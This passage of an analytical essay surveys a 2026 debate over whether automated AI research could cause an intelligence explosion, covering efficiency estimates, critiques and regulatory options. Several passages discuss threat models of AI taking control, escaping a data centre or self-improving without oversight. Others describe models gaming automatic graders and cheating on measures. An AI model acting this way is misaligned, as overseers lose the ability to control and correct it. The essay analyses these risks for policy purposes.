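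This is consistent with an earlier essay in which Moll and Imas wrote that an explosion in AI's capabilities was already happening. They were describing how fast AI was improving, not whether it could sustain that pace by itself. AI could improve very fast because companies keep spending more on it, then slow down when the money runs out.

Tadepalli tries to calculate whether AI could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. AI has to improve in both capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks). If AI gets more efficient but can't do some essential task, research has to wait for people to do it. If it can do more tasks without getting more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work.

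Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the answer is more than one, each round of research improves efficiency by more than enough to sustain the next. His estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion, which requires both figures to be above one, occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations.

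That doesn't mean the chance of an explosion is 49 per cent. The model includes the computing power that runs the automated researchers, but not what they would need for experiments or for training new models, and a shortage of computing power for either could prevent an explosion. Published estimates of efficiency progress also differ by a factor of about ten. There were no explosions in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but 85 per cent of the fastest fifth had one. Naam's figure isn't directly comparable with Tadepalli's, but with data this uncertain, it isn't surprising that one finds the loop far too weak and the other close to strong enough.

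The model also bears on Smith's combination argument. In older models of research, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Because computers are fast and software is easy to copy, AI provides something like an unlimited supply of students. They could do an enormous amount of research, but if some tasks need a researcher like Radford, the work would still stop at those tasks.

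### The case for an explosion

Patel thinks AI will soon be as good at AI research as Radford. He argues that AI research is like mathematics, where AI went from mediocre to superhuman in a few years because computers could check its answers and it could practise thousands of times. In passages Smith quotes, Patel also says AI already works about ten times as fast as people. In later replies to critics, Patel imagines AI researchers making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

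One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also cited a study he had helped fund, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in law or medicine, so AI systems doing research might be able to as well.

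Other warnings are more urgent. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act. After METR's assessment came out, Cotra calculated by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding.

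Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted AI might take control within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until developers are much better at making AI safe and secure. It is hard to see how anyone could automate mines and chip factories by then, starting from the robots of late 2026, so AI would probably have to take control while it still depended on people for its hardware. If Christiano is right, Smith's three conditions are too strict, and anyone who waited for all of them to be met would act too late.

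Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's figures by expecting superintelligence that year.

### Would a brilliant AI researcher be good at anything else?

Tom Reed doubts that automated AI research would produce general superintelligence, even if it went very well. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most tasks give it nothing to practise on. The internet is full of code, so a model can learn programming from examples of the work itself. For most other jobs, it has only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no public archive shows step by step how start-ups persuade investors.

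Better learning methods wouldn't solve this where the data don't exist. Reed argues that simulations wouldn't either, because researchers in a data centre can't tell whether a simulated customer or voter behaves like a real one. They would end up improving scores that no longer meant much. He points out that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one popular programming benchmark. Reed also describes spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, and finding his plans useless within minutes because the other players didn't do what he expected. He thinks an AI that broke out of a data centre would have a similar experience.

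Patel replies that breakthroughs in how machines learn tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, to translate languages, and it turned out to be good at writing and making pictures. Reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple programs. A result from after Reed's essay also favours Patel. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people usually needed, so it could learn a new game without having practised it. But those games have fixed rules and no opponents with plans of their own. The models that did best on Epoch's own work in November also still fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee.

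If Reed is right, AI can get the experience it needs only by working throughout the economy. That would make an overnight takeover from inside a data centre unlikely, but not a slower one, because AI would get more practice at running things as people gave it more jobs.

### Smith's answer in November

Smith changed how he wrote about an intelligence explosion several times. In December 2025 he wrote that the question of what a godlike AI would do seemed, at first sight, "utterly unknowable". By July he was remarking on how little had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion". Introducing Naam's first post in September, he called himself agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion was coming, and added that AI would look godlike by 2040 either way.

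In his November essay, Smith argues that people who worry about AI pay too much attention to whether an explosion is near, because steady progress could be just as dangerous. If AI's ability doubled every year and the pace of doubling never increased, it would still be about a thousand times greater after ten years. Smith's bet in March didn't require an explosion either. Companies could meet all three conditions through ordinary engineering, by building agents that remember more, robots that do more jobs, and factories that need fewer workers.

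Williams separates AI's direction from the speed and scale of the change, which makes Smith's position easier to defend. Someone can agree with Naam about the speed and still expect AI to end up far more capable than people. Mowshowitz also concedes that people might gradually lose the ability to change course. A gradual loss could be harder to prevent, since no particular step would look like the one to refuse.

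The speed of AI progress matters because governments need time to notice a problem, agree on a response and find out whether it works. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time. Speed also affects which policy makes sense. Someone who expects ten years of steady progress can reasonably start with safety research and new laws, while someone who expects an explosion next year would want a pause.

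The speed of progress also affects how much power one company or one AI could gain over the rest. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead. If AI's ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's, but if it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. Steady progress would give rivals, and the defences they build, a much better chance of keeping up. Smith is right that avoiding an explosion wouldn't make people safe, but an explosion would leave them with fewer ways to recover from a mistake.

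### Which condition could people restrict?

Narayanan argues that regulation should focus on fully autonomous self-improvement, which is close to part of Smith's condition C, because it could end people's control over AI. He thinks people can otherwise stay in control without checking every task, as long as they take part at enough points in the overall process and invest in understanding what AI is doing. He also argues that this kind of regulation would be more practical than limits on computing power.

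Such a rule would go against what AI companies want. In his introduction to Naam's post, Smith reproduces a report that using AI to do AI research is OpenAI's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. Restricting autonomy or robots would be unpopular because customers want both. Smith doubts that humanity will try to impose such limits. In a footnote that Asia Times reprinted, he jokes that if AI conquers people, they will be using it to sell business software until the end.

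In the same footnote, Smith says he is far more worried that terrorists could use AI to help them make a biological weapon. None of his three restrictions would prevent this, because a terrorist already has a motive, a memory and a pair of hands, and needs only knowledge from the AI. The combination argument applies more directly here than to a takeover, because a system that knows every field could give one person expertise that used to require a team. How much that helps depends on how much of the difficulty is knowledge rather than laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Smith doesn't estimate the risk. Reducing it would mean controlling who can get help with dangerous biology, even from an AI that never acts on its own.
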